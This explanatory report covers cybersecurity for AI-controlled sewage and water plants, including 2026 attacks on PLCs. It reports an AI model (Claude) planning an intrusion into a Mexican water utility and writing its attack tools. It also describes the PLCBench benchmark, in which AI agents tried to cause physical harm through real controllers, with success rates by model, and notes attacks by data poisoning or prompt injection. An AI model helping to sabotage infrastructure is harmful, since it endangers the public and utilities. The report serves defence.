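# Cybersecurity of AI-Driven Sanitation and Industrial Control Systems: Vulnerabilities, Monitoring and Response

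## How AI-driven sanitation and control systems are built

Sewage works, drinking-water plants, waste-sorting halls and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). OT used to be isolated, with specialized hardware, proprietary communication protocols and no outside connections. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how plants have since adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols to gain remote access and links to business systems, and have lost much of that isolation. Attackers were gaining access to water and sewage controllers well before AI was added to them.

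Operators now add AI models to this equipment. Some predict when a pump will fail, others suggest how much air or chemical to use, and a growing number change the settings themselves. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) studied a French rollout in which Veolia had switched on AI control of aeration at more than 200 sewage plants by July 2025. Cybersecurity for such a plant has to cover the original control equipment, the AI model and every link between them.

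### From an oxygen probe to the model and back

In activated sludge, a very common wastewater treatment process, bacteria in a large basin consume the pollutants, and blowers push air through the water to give the bacteria oxygen. AI vendors start with aeration because it typically uses more than half of a plant's electricity.

Suppose a probe in the basin measures 1.6 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre. The probe sends this reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. The PLC compares the reading with its setpoint, or target value, of say 2.0 and speeds up the blower. The probe then measures again. This kind of control loop needs no AI and repeats at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes.

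SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software layer above the PLC, through which staff watch and command many controllers. It collects the reading at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), shows it on the operator display (the human-machine interface, or HMI), and raises an alarm if the value leaves its permitted range. It also saves the reading in a data store called a historian.

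The model usually works from data in the historian or a cloud copy, and it seldom uses raw readings. In *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin for Wastewater Operations*, Johnson, Yang and colleagues describe a cloud system on trial at four US plants. The system first cleans the data and fills the gaps. A process simulation then works backwards from airflow and oxygen to estimate the incoming pollution for each 15-minute interval. A machine-learning model uses those estimates, weather forecasts and river levels to forecast the next 24 hours, and an optimiser searches for the best settings.

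Filling gaps in the data is a bigger part of building these systems than one might expect. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes a simulator trained on two years of data from the Danish plant at Avedøre. In that data, 43% of the values are missing and the readings arrive 1 to 20 minutes apart.

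A soft sensor calculates a value instead of measuring it directly. At the Agua Nueva plant in Arizona, a soft sensor showed that an ammonia probe was reading too high. Staff had calibrated the probe against test kits that sulfides in the water had skewed. The calculation can also be wrong. When staff at the same plant took one basin out of service, the software continued to halve the sludge-removal rate as if two basins were running, and its estimate of the solids in the water drifted above the measurements. SUEZ, the French water company, advertises virtual sensors at its Elancourt plant partly because they reduce the need for additional physical ones. This saves money but leaves fewer independent measurements to check the model against.

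The model's output then goes back to the control system. If the model lowers the setpoint from 2.0 to 1.8, its software sends the new value to SCADA or to the PLC, and the PLC adjusts the blower until the probe measures 1.8. The AI sets the target, but the PLC still runs the machine. If the link to the AI drops, a well-designed PLC continues with a stored setpoint. However, the PLC will hold a bad setpoint from the AI as precisely as a good one.

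### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly arrange all this equipment in the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from machinery at level 0 to company networks at levels 4 and 5. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

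| Level | What sits there | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes, valves, pumps, blowers | None as a rule; this level supplies the data for training |
| 1 | PLCs and similar local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or keep a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator displays for one process | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble |
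| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Office and company networks | Language models, AI agents, analysis of combined OT and IT data |

Predictive models mostly run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Cloud services do not fit this hierarchy well, because it is meant to keep several steps between an office computer and a blower, and a cloud model that writes setpoints connects the outside world to level 1 or 2 in one step.

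### How much authority the AI has

An AI that only advises cannot act on the plant itself. Simethy and colleagues built an offline simulator that projects ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen 12 to 36 hours ahead under different aeration plans. An operator can use it to compare the plans before the next shift and then choose how to run the basin.

Under an approval arrangement, the software proposes a specific command and a person accepts or rejects it. The four US pilots come close to this, although Johnson and colleagues, whose data run to early 2024, class them all as advisory. The arrangement may have changed since. At the Durham plant in Oregon, staff type the recommended chemical doses into SCADA menus at fixed times of day. The project left out a direct connection for cybersecurity reasons. Manual entry is more secure than an "accept" button, which would require a working electronic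 path from the model to the controller. Only the correctness of the software would then keep unapproved commands off that path.

Human approval has its own vulnerabilities. Agua Nueva's system recommends oxygen setpoints twice a day, and experience there suggested that staff would rather receive the recommendations by email or text message than on the dashboard. If they arrive by email, the mailbox becomes part of the control system, even if no one secures it as such.

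The French plants went further and let the AI change setpoints. Each plant began in local mode, with fixed thresholds on site. For the next two to three months, a start-up called Purecontrol set the thresholds centrally while its AI models learned the plant. The AI then took over aeration, but only while the plant's managers authorised it. After installation, it ran 58% of the time. Abitbol and colleagues attribute 46% of the interrupted hours to managers withholding authorisation, 24% to Purecontrol's staff taking over by hand and 30% to lost connections. They inferred the first two causes from authorisation and control-mode records and assigned the remaining hours to lost connections. Anyone investigating an incident at such a plant would first have to establish who or what was in control at the time.

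With other equipment, designers have less choice about how much authority to give the AI. In a waste-sorting hall, a camera films a conveyor belt, a model labels each item, and a robot arm or a jet of air removes it a moment later. Nobody could approve every pick, although the same camera could be used only to report what the waste contains. A floor-cleaning robot in a railway station also steers itself around people, while staff choose where and when it cleans. An interlock makes this autonomy tolerable. It is a protection independent of the AI that blocks or stops a dangerous action whatever command arrives. On the robot, it may be a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels.

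### Who controls what

The operator, often a municipality or a contractor working for one, runs the plant and decides whether the AI may act. The integrator designs, connects and often maintains the operator's control equipment. It frequently wrote the PLC program, and it may keep a remote connection for repairs. Equipment vendors supply the blowers, probes and PLCs with their built-in software. CISA notes that some of these devices now contain AI and may need an internet connection for it, so an operator can acquire AI without intending to. The AI vendor controls the model, its retraining and usually the software that sends the setpoints. The cloud host controls the machines and accounts used to run the model and this software, and normally knows nothing about the basin being controlled.

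In practice these roles overlap. Purecontrol is both AI vendor and host, because it runs its own servers. It also runs a fleet service, meaning a vendor's central service that monitors, updates or commands equipment at many customers' sites. Its computing equipment serves some 500 plants, and Abitbol and colleagues put that equipment's peak power draw at no more than about 5.6 kilowatts, roughly what two electric kettles use. *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants* describes a similar cloud service from the engineering firm Jacobs, with eight full-scale plants. A fault or an intruder in such a service can affect every connected plant at once, which a fault or an intruder in a single plant's PLC could not do.

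Responsibility is much more concentrated than control. NIST holds the operating organisation's senior management completely responsible for OT cybersecurity and for any safety incident caused by a cyber incident. CISA advises operators to define each party's role explicitly and to negotiate the power to disable AI features themselves. Useful questions for any plant are who can turn off the AI outside working hours and whether that person needs the vendor's servers to do it.

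### Safety, security and the order of priorities

Plant engineers and security staff often mean different things when they talk about keeping a system safe. Functional safety concerns physical harm to people, property or the environment, which can occur without an attacker, as when a corroded valve injures someone. Cybersecurity concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. Stealing a copy of a customer list breaches confidentiality even if it endangers no one.

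Security and safety can also conflict. Locking a display after three wrong passwords, which is sensible in an office, is hazardous in a control room if it locks out an operator when a tank is about to overflow. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

OT also reverses the usual priorities of office security, where stolen data is the first concern. NIST puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety above all of them. Someone who copies a year of oxygen readings learns how the plant runs but doesn't affect the water. If the oxygen reading is 2.5 mg/L while the true value is 0.4, the PLC slows the blowers, the bacteria run short of air and the operator sees nothing wrong. Outages are also serious because sewage keeps arriving while the servers are down. Staff then need manual operation (running equipment by hand or local switch, without the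 AI or remote control), and CISA warns that people who rely on AI can lose that skill. Confidentiality still matters for network diagrams and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years.

Interlocks help most against sudden dangers. The larger safety systems that NIST describes in refineries and chemical plants have their own sensors, logic and actuators. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from the control system, though some newer designs let the two communicate. A sewage plant may rely on a simple float switch wired to a pump, which reacts when the level in a tank rises but not when the bacteria have had too little air for several days.

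### An invented example: 40 sewage plants

Slow biological harm of that kind is the main hazard in the following running example, which is entirely invented. A vendor is installing AI at 40 municipal sewage plants. At each plant, a model adjusts the dissolved-oxygen setpoint between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L every five minutes, and a PLC drives the blowers to hold it. A language-model assistant answers operators' questions. Cellular links reach remote pumping stations, the small unstaffed sites that lift sewage on its way to the plant.

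The system makes a decision every five minutes, which adds up to 288 a day at each plant and 11,520 across the fleet, compared with two a day at Agua Nueva. Nobody will approve that many one at a time. The limits also apply only to the oxygen setpoint, so the actual level in the water can still fall below 1.0 if a heavy load arrives while the blowers are already at full speed.

With too little air, the bacteria break down less organic matter and convert less ammonia to nitrate, as *Effect of Operating Parameters on the Performance of Integrated Fixed-Film Activated Sludge* explains for a close variant of the process. The leftover pollution then feeds bacteria in the river, which remove dissolved oxygen from the water, according to the State of Michigan's *Activated Sludge Manual*. Long spells of low oxygen can also favour thread-like bacteria that stop the sludge from settling properly. This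 condition, called bulking, lowers the quality of the treated water, and correcting the setpoint does not cure it the same day. Too little air may also raise emissions. In a trial reported in *Successful year-round mainstream partial nitritation anammox*, cutting the airflow by a factor of 2.3 raised emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, by a factor of 3.4. That trial used a specialised process, and its figures do not carry over to ordinary plants.

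Too much air mainly wastes electricity, but it can also harm treatment. *How to Control Activated Sludge with Online Sensors*, from Xylem, which sells such sensors, notes that high oxygen has no benefit once the ammonia is gone, and that turning the blowers off then leaves more capacity for denitrification, the step in which bacteria turn nitrate into nitrogen gas. Oxygen that spills into denitrification zones also uses up the easily digested carbon those bacteria need. An over-aerated plant can therefore remove ammonia well but still have poor total nitrogen removal.

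Whether a setpoint of 1.0 or 3.0 is suitable depends on conditions at the time. A setpoint of 1.0 may be enough on a quiet night but may let ammonia through during a morning peak, so a harmful setpoint can be well within the permitted range.

Operators traditionally guard against this by blowing in more air than they expect to need, because a breach of the discharge limits costs more than wasted power. Abitbol and colleagues write the choice as

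$$F(a) = \frac{\psi - p}{\phi + \psi}$$

where $a$ is the air supplied, $F(a)$ the probability that the need turns out no higher than $a$, $\psi$ the cost of each unit too little, $\phi$ the cost of each unit too much and $p$ the price of electricity. With made-up costs of 10, 1 and 1, the right-hand side is 9/11, so the operator supplies enough air for about 82 cases in 100. A better forecast narrows the range of likely needs, and the same 82% then takes less air. In France, full-time AI control cut the plants' electricity use by 5.4%, with no loss of water quality.

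The saving comes from running with a smaller safety margin. The French plants coped better with heavy rain and pollution peaks under AI than without it, but the study did not test falsified readings. If someone fed the model false readings, a plant with a smaller margin would probably have less spare oxygen to absorb the error.

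## What attackers have done, and how AI tools help them

There is no publicly known case of an attacker feeding false readings to a sewage plant's AI. Known attackers have mostly targeted PLCs they could reach over the internet, and much of what they did was crude. AI vendors should still study these cases, because an AI sends its setpoints to the same kinds of PLCs, often over the same kind of cellular link.

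News reports about AI and plant security often fail to distinguish three kinds of attack. Attackers can use AI as a tool against any plant, even one without AI. They can attack a plant that runs AI without noticing the model. Or they can work through the plant's own AI, for instance by corrupting its data or planting instructions for its assistant. Evidence of attackers using AI as a tool grew quickly during 2026, but as of early December 2026, no attacks through a plant's own AI had been publicly confirmed.

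### The July 2026 campaign

On 28 July 2026, Minnesota's state IT agency disclosed a coordinated attack on more than 30 community water systems. TechRadar reported that the attackers had targeted the operational technology (OT) that runs pumps, wells, water towers and sewage lift stations, rather than office networks. Two days later, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July.

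Nobody has published a national count of the utilities attacked. According to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. The number of utilities breached may be lower, because one utility can own several such systems and an attacker can target a system without getting in. O'Mara (2026), in *Hackers Target Water Infrastructure*, reported the figure as more than 100 utilities in 12 states and credited both numbers to CISA. But the 12-state count comes from press reports such as CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, which relied on unnamed sources. The only official count of states is the FBI's "at least seven".

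The attackers changed the PLCs' network addresses and set new passwords on them, in some cases apparently turning on password protection that had been off. SCADA could no longer reach the PLCs at their old addresses, and engineers could not log in even after finding the devices. The FBI had seen this only on two Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, but it advised owners of other brands to take the same precautions. Some victims had similar network setups provided by outside firms, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack on those firms' other customers.

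At least one organisation also found altered PLC programs. Its staff noticed unexpected differences at several sites in the ladder logic, the diagram-like code used for many PLC programs. A utility with one site has nothing to compare its program against unless it keeps a known-good copy, which is a verified copy stored separately.

The physical effects were mostly limited. Utilities told the FBI of flooding and of lost pressure, which could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some issued boil-water notices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the plant in Braham, Minnesota, briefly went offline. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), a summary from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing body, also mentions long periods of manual operation. CISA had seen attackers target utilities of every size, including some with mature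 security programmes.

eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* found no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water as of late August. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS that the attackers had disrupted operations in "a very small number of cases". The harm to each utility depended on the PLC's model, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

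Suppose the same attackers had reached a PLC at one of the 40 plants in the running example. The AI would keep calculating a new oxygen setpoint every five minutes, but none would reach the PLC. If the PLC kept running, it would hold the last setpoint it received. To the vendor, this would look like a dropped connection, which the French rollout showed to be routine. A vendor who waits for the link to come back could leave an attack unanswered for its first hours.

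### Who was behind it

Suspicion fell on Iran at once. On 31 July, several US officials told reporters that intelligence agencies had assessed Iran as the likely culprit in Minnesota, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, from the National Rural Water Association and CISA, was more careful, leaving attribution to the federal investigation and noting only that the timing coincided with Iranian-affiliated attacks on PLCs. The US government had not officially named anyone by 12 August, when WNYC's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* appeared. On 20 August, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, still referred to suspected Iran-linked groups.

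The security firm Palo Alto Networks made a more specific attribution on 30 November, when it published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) by its research team, Unit 42. US agencies connect the group, CyberAv3ngers, to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the researchers found that the group had spent 18 months building up and rotating rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software. The group needed no custom malware, and its traffic could pass for an authorised engineer's.

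Press accounts of the report differ on whether all this activity belongs to one campaign. IntelFusions presents the servers as preparation for the tampering at US water utilities. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes a new campaign against US and British water and energy companies by the hackers behind the earlier attacks. As of 4 December 2026, the case against Iran for the July wave rested on an intelligence assessment relayed by unnamed officials and on one company's research. As far as is publicly known, the US government had not formally accused Iran.

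The attackers' name probably matters less to a plant manager than how they prepared. Attackers who rent servers for 18 months are likely to come back, and a list of known malicious programs won't catch them if they use the same software as the integrator.

### Altered programs and disabled alarms

A campaign that began earlier in 2026 was harder for staff to notice than an attack that locks them out. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury described it on 7 April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026; AA26-097A). They updated the advisory on 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks.

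The agencies wrote that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs in water and sewage, energy and local government since at least March. The targets included Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens equipment. The attackers copied project files, which hold a PLC's program and settings, then changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also falsified the values on operator displays, so a plant could look normal from the control room. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to staff. At one site, the attackers kept the logic that ran the downstream equipment and added code that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits.

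The agencies learned this from working with the victims, so it is stronger evidence than most press accounts of the July wave. However, they did not name the victims or give a total. They reported operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases".

A vendor may describe shutdown logic in the PLC as an interlock because the AI cannot change it, but the advisory implies that an intruder who can rewrite the PLC could. A float switch wired directly to the pump is independent of such an intruder, provided that no one can override it through the PLC. If the model takes its readings from the same SCADA data as the falsified display, it will optimise the plant for conditions that do not exist.

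The simplest defence is to take PLCs off the public internet and route all remote access through a gateway that checks and records it. Many PLCs also have a key switch with a "run" position that blocks changes to the program. The FBI and EPA advise leaving the switch in that position except during planned updates. They also advise checking the program before turning the key, because the switch will also protect anything an attacker has already loaded.

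Such attacks predate 2026. In 2000, a former contractor used radio commands to release sewage in Maroochy, Australia. In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers began a campaign that compromised at least 75 Unitronics devices. The attackers replaced valid PLC programs with their own, although later accounts focus on the political messages they left on the screens. In March 2026, EPA warned US water systems that events in the Middle East could lead to more such attacks.

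Outside the United States, intruders got into Polish water plants in 2025. Separately, CERT Polska, a Polish incident-response team, reported destructive activity that hit industrial devices as well as ordinary IT. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at about the time the US water attacks began. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown in late August.

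### An AI-assisted intruder in Monterrey

The FBI and EPA notice on the July attacks does not mention AI. Changing the address and password of an exposed PLC takes little skill, so the attackers may not have needed AI. The best-documented case of AI-assisted hacking at a water utility happened some months earlier, in Mexico.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's working files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine those concerning the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

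The intruder used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected most of the tools. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules assembled from publicly known techniques. A tool for controlling the compromised machines went from basic to professional in two days. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours.

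The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and showed no particular interest in water and little knowledge of industrial equipment. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the business side. Although the intruder had given it no industrial context, Claude identified the server as a valuable target because it might lead to the plant. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many passwords, all of which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the OT.

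This was a serious breach of a water company's offices and a failed attempt to break into its controls. Headlines about an AI hacking a water plant overstate what happened. But the server's only login check was a single password, and a weaker one might have failed. An AI vendor would also collect plant data from this kind of server. A second login factor, or a connection that physically lets data flow only outwards, would have reduced the reliance on a strong password.

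Claude also worked quickly, identifying the route to the plant within hours of getting into the office network. A human intruder usually takes considerably longer. If the operator's security contractor reviews the logs once a week, the review will come too late to stop an attack this fast.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) that attackers had used AI to write scripts for Siemens PLCs in US plants. The scripts could read and change a PLC's memory and program, and the attackers disguised them as ordinary monitoring software. Water and wastewater is among the most heavily targeted sectors, along with manufacturing, energy, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The advisory also lists Siemens's F-series safety controllers as targets.

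The agencies believe the attackers were exploring their targets, testing their tools on particular models and preparing for later disruption. They reported no physical damage from the scripts and did not say how many sites were affected or who the attackers were. This activity should not be treated as part of the July attacks, in which the FBI had seen only Rockwell controllers affected.

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack tools for industrial equipment. Dragos had been more reserved, arguing that current models offered no new industrial capabilities. It said it had seen no real attacker with the kind of autonomous AI that some commentators feared. In its view, AI applied known techniques quickly and made industrial systems easier for intruders already in the office network to notice.

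These positions are closer than they sound. Dragos also wrote that attackers now need less skill and less knowledge of OT, and the agencies agree that the scripts rely on known flaws and public software. They differ mainly on how reassuring the lack of new methods is. It is not very reassuring, because many plants evidently couldn't withstand the old methods. In July, attackers disrupted water utilities by changing passwords and network addresses. Until then, plants had been protected partly because few people both understood PLCs and wanted to attack a water utility, and AI makes PLCs easier to understand.

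Dragos had published its view by May, based on an intrusion that ended in February. In August, the agencies described tools made specifically for industrial controllers, so the claim that AI offers nothing specific to OT now needs narrowing, though the claim that AI has invented no new kind of industrial attack still stands. Experts whom Sabin interviewed after the August advisory similarly said that AI cuts the time and expertise an attack needs without changing how attackers get in. One of them, Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks, pointed out that attackers once might have had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could target it.

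However, neither the agencies nor Dragos measured how much time AI saved. "Dramatically" is the agencies' judgement, and "days or weeks" is Dragos's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

### How much help the AI needs

In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an experiment in which its researchers asked Claude to adapt a working attack they had built for one WAGO controller to a similar controller. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the first version of Claude they tried, Sonnet 4.6, eventually crashed the controller but could not take it over. The second, Opus 4.6, succeeded. The work took eight hours in total, and the researchers had to steer the AI away from dead ends. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout said that it needed help with "what to exploit and how". Once Claude had solved the last major problem, it produced two working versions of the attack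 in 12 minutes.

The experiment shows that AI can help an expert extend an attack from one product to the next. It doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because the researchers who helped had built the original attack. It's also unclear how much time the AI saved, because there is no figure for the same researchers working alone to compare with the eight hours.

When Claude tried to improve its finished attack, it left the controller unusable. That failure would still serve an attacker who wants to stop a pumping station rather than keep quiet, lasting access. An AI that lacks the skill to take over a PLC may still be able to destroy it. Operators should therefore keep a spare controller as well as a known-good copy of the program, since the copy is useless without a working device to run it.

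### PLCBench: from access to physical effect

An intruder who controls a PLC may still fail to cause physical harm, because the value they change may not affect the process or the control program may overwrite it a moment later. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and react to the results, could use network access to cause a lasting physical effect without human help.

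The researchers connected four real controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heating process, a combined heating and mixing process, and a set of four linked tanks. Each agent got the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. It had 100 actions and one hour, and a run counted as a success only if the harmful state lasted 30 seconds without a break. Software outside the agent's reach judged the outcome from recorded data, so an agent could not succeed by falsely claiming success.

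Five models tried each of the 16 combinations three times, which makes 240 runs. Of these, 75 succeeded, or 31.3%.

| Model | Successful runs (of 48) | Combinations with at least one success (of 16) | Combinations with three successes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

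GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 19% of theirs. Defenders have to plan for the best model an attacker can get, so the 79% figure is more relevant than the average, though it will soon be out of date.

In 98 runs, agents never obtained a valid reading from the controller, which was one of the two main points at which they failed. Nearly all of these failures involved the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi devices, whose communication protocols gave most models trouble. On the Siemens controller, every agent got a reading in every run, and GPT 5.5 reached the harmful goal in all 12 of its attempts. That controller belongs to the S7-300 series, which the August advisory lists as a target. Unusual protocols slowed the attack down but are not a reliable defense, since GPT 5.5 still reached that goal in 9 of 12 runs on the Beckhoff and 6 of 12 on the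 Mitsubishi.

The other obstacle was the process itself. In 62 runs, an agent changed a value that the control loop used but failed to hold the harmful state for long enough. In the heating process, for example, the goal was a temperature above 130°C, but a protective trip forced cooling above 135°C, so the agent had to stay between the two. The four linked tanks were harder still, with 11 successes in 60 runs, compared with 25 in 60 for the single tank. The single-tank result matters to water utilities because a water tower or a lift station is roughly a single tank with a pump.

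Agents also did better when they could see more of the process's internal state. The share of runs that went from a relevant change to the final goal rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. AI projects collect this kind of information in historians and cloud copies. Live process data therefore seems to deserve better protection than its usual ranking in OT security suggests, since OT security usually puts confidentiality last, as the NIST guidance does.

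The 31% and 79% figures do not measure the chance that an AI could sabotage a real plant. The agents started with a connection to the controller, which the Monterrey intruder never obtained, and no operator was present to notice a rising tank level and take over. Thirty seconds is also far too short to harm the bacteria in an aeration basin. An attacker would have to keep the air too low for days while staff sampled and inspected the water. The test understates the danger in other ways, because Zhou and colleagues counted a model's refusal as a failure and did not let agents alter the control program, which the attackers in the April advisory had done.

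### Breaking into the office network

PLCBench leaves out the first step of an attack, getting into the organisation. Attackers have begun to use AI for this step too. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, September 2026) describes a real case in which an attacker with autonomous AI agents breached a company's ordinary business network, not a plant, within hours.

For a utility, such speed makes the boundary between office and plant more important. PLCBench suggests that a capable AI with a connection to a PLC on the plant side can often cause a physical effect. In Monterrey, the attempt to cross the boundary failed at a login page. No publicly known attacker has yet used AI to get from a utility's office network to physical damage. A good barrier gives an operator a decent chance of preventing such an attack, so an AI vendor's request for a permanent connection through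 it warrants close scrutiny.

### Attacks on plants that use AI, and attacks through the AI

It is unknown how many of the plants attacked in 2026 were running AI. The agencies published the makes of the controllers and the changes made to them, but not whether a model was sending them setpoints. Some of the plants may well have had one. It would have made little difference in an attack like those in July, because the attackers left neither operators nor AI able to control the PLC.

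An attacker could also cause damage through a plant's own AI by falsifying the readings used for its decisions, tampering with its training data or the model itself, or slipping instructions into text that a language-model assistant processes. In Monterrey, Claude was the intruder's tool and not part of the utility's equipment, though the case is sometimes mistaken for an attack of this kind.

The absence of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Attackers have had little reason to target the model because they could command PLCs directly and few plants give AI enough authority to make an attack worthwhile. But utilities are under pressure to take their PLCs off the internet, and AI control is spreading. A vendor's cloud service may then become the easiest way in.

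Such an attack would also be hard to recognise. Staff would notice a locked PLC within minutes, but a model that gives a basin slightly too little air for a week looks like one that is badly tuned or has drifted, meaning that it has lost accuracy because the plant or its data changed, without any attack. Staff would probably recalibrate a probe and ask the vendor to retrain the model, without investigating further. Unless somebody had kept the original readings, the model version and a record of every setpoint, investigators could not later distinguish the attack from poor tuning or drift, and it would never be counted as an attack.

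## Exposed controllers, stolen credentials and fleet services

An intruder who can log in to a controller, or to the vendor's service that commands it, can change a plant's oxygen setpoint without knowing anything about the AI model. The weaknesses that allow this are ordinary, and most are older than the AI. They usually exist because someone needed remote access to equipment such as pumps.

### Controllers on the public internet

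A cellular link is often the only practical connection to a sewage lift station. The installer fits a modem and sets it to pass internet traffic straight to the PLC. The setup keeps working, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

Forescout (2026) warns that, depending on the settings, the protocol Rockwell's controllers use can let outsiders who reach a device read information from it or change its configuration without logging in. Forescout found no confirmation that the July 2026 attackers had exploited any software flaw, and the reported effects did not require one, so patches alone would probably not have stopped them. A gateway prevents this unauthenticated access if the PLC accepts no other connection from outside.

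Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, counted 4,148 exposed Rockwell hosts (internet addresses that answer as Rockwell devices) worldwide on 30 July, 2,945 of them in the United States (*CISA Alert*, 2026). Censys also found 4,117 hosts for the Siemens S7-1200 series, 86% of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria. Forescout counted 4,407 Rockwell devices on 3 August, including 2,844 in the United States.

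In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) counted only 1,512 US controllers for the security firm Flare and explained why the totals disagree. One site may use several addresses. About a third of the hosts in Censys's data were modems with a controller behind them, and some were decoys researchers had set up to attract attackers. Many devices also drop off the network and come back, so Flare's count rose to 2,810 when it collected data for a month. Cheek estimates that 1,600 to 2,100 separate US installations are reachable at any moment, but has only moderate confidence in this range because the sample was not random.

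Forescout's count of exposed Rockwell devices fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. But for industrial equipment of all makes, Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. About 70% of them are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration record often names the telephone company instead of the equipment's owner. A researcher who finds an exposed PLC can then warn only the telephone company, which has no authority over the device, and the owner may never hear of the problem.

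A utility can't tell from these totals whether its own controllers are exposed. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) advises members to check their own addresses more than once, since a single scan may miss a device whose link is down at the time.

### Passwords and unsupported devices

Plants share PLC passwords because the night shift, the integrator and holiday cover all need access. Changing a password could leave a technician unable to restart a pump at night, so it stays the same for years and people who have left still know it. An intruder who obtains it can do whatever an engineer can, and the login looks legitimate. Leaving the password feature off is no safer, because an intruder can then set a password and lock the owner out, as happened in July.

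The FBI and EPA recommend complex, unique passwords, but this advice helps less on some older equipment. Forescout lists a low limit on password length among the known flaws of the MicroLogix models attacked in July. A gateway in front of the PLC is the better remedy. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury point out that a gateway can require a second login factor even if the PLC cannot, and can block repeated guesses. It can also give each person a separate account, so when a technician leaves, the plant can close that account without changing everyone else's password.

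Unsupported devices stay in service because they still work. Replacing a PLC means converting its program, testing the result and taking the station out of service for a while, and the pump runs no better afterward. Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100 in April 2022, and Forescout expects no further patches for it, so any flaw that an attacker learns about will stay open. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to keep a rolling 12-month forecast of equipment due to lose support, review it every quarter, and replace or isolate each device by a firm date.

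A new PLC behind the same open modem is as easy to reach as the old one, so a utility that can afford only one job this year should close the connection before replacing the PLC.

### Modems that nobody recorded

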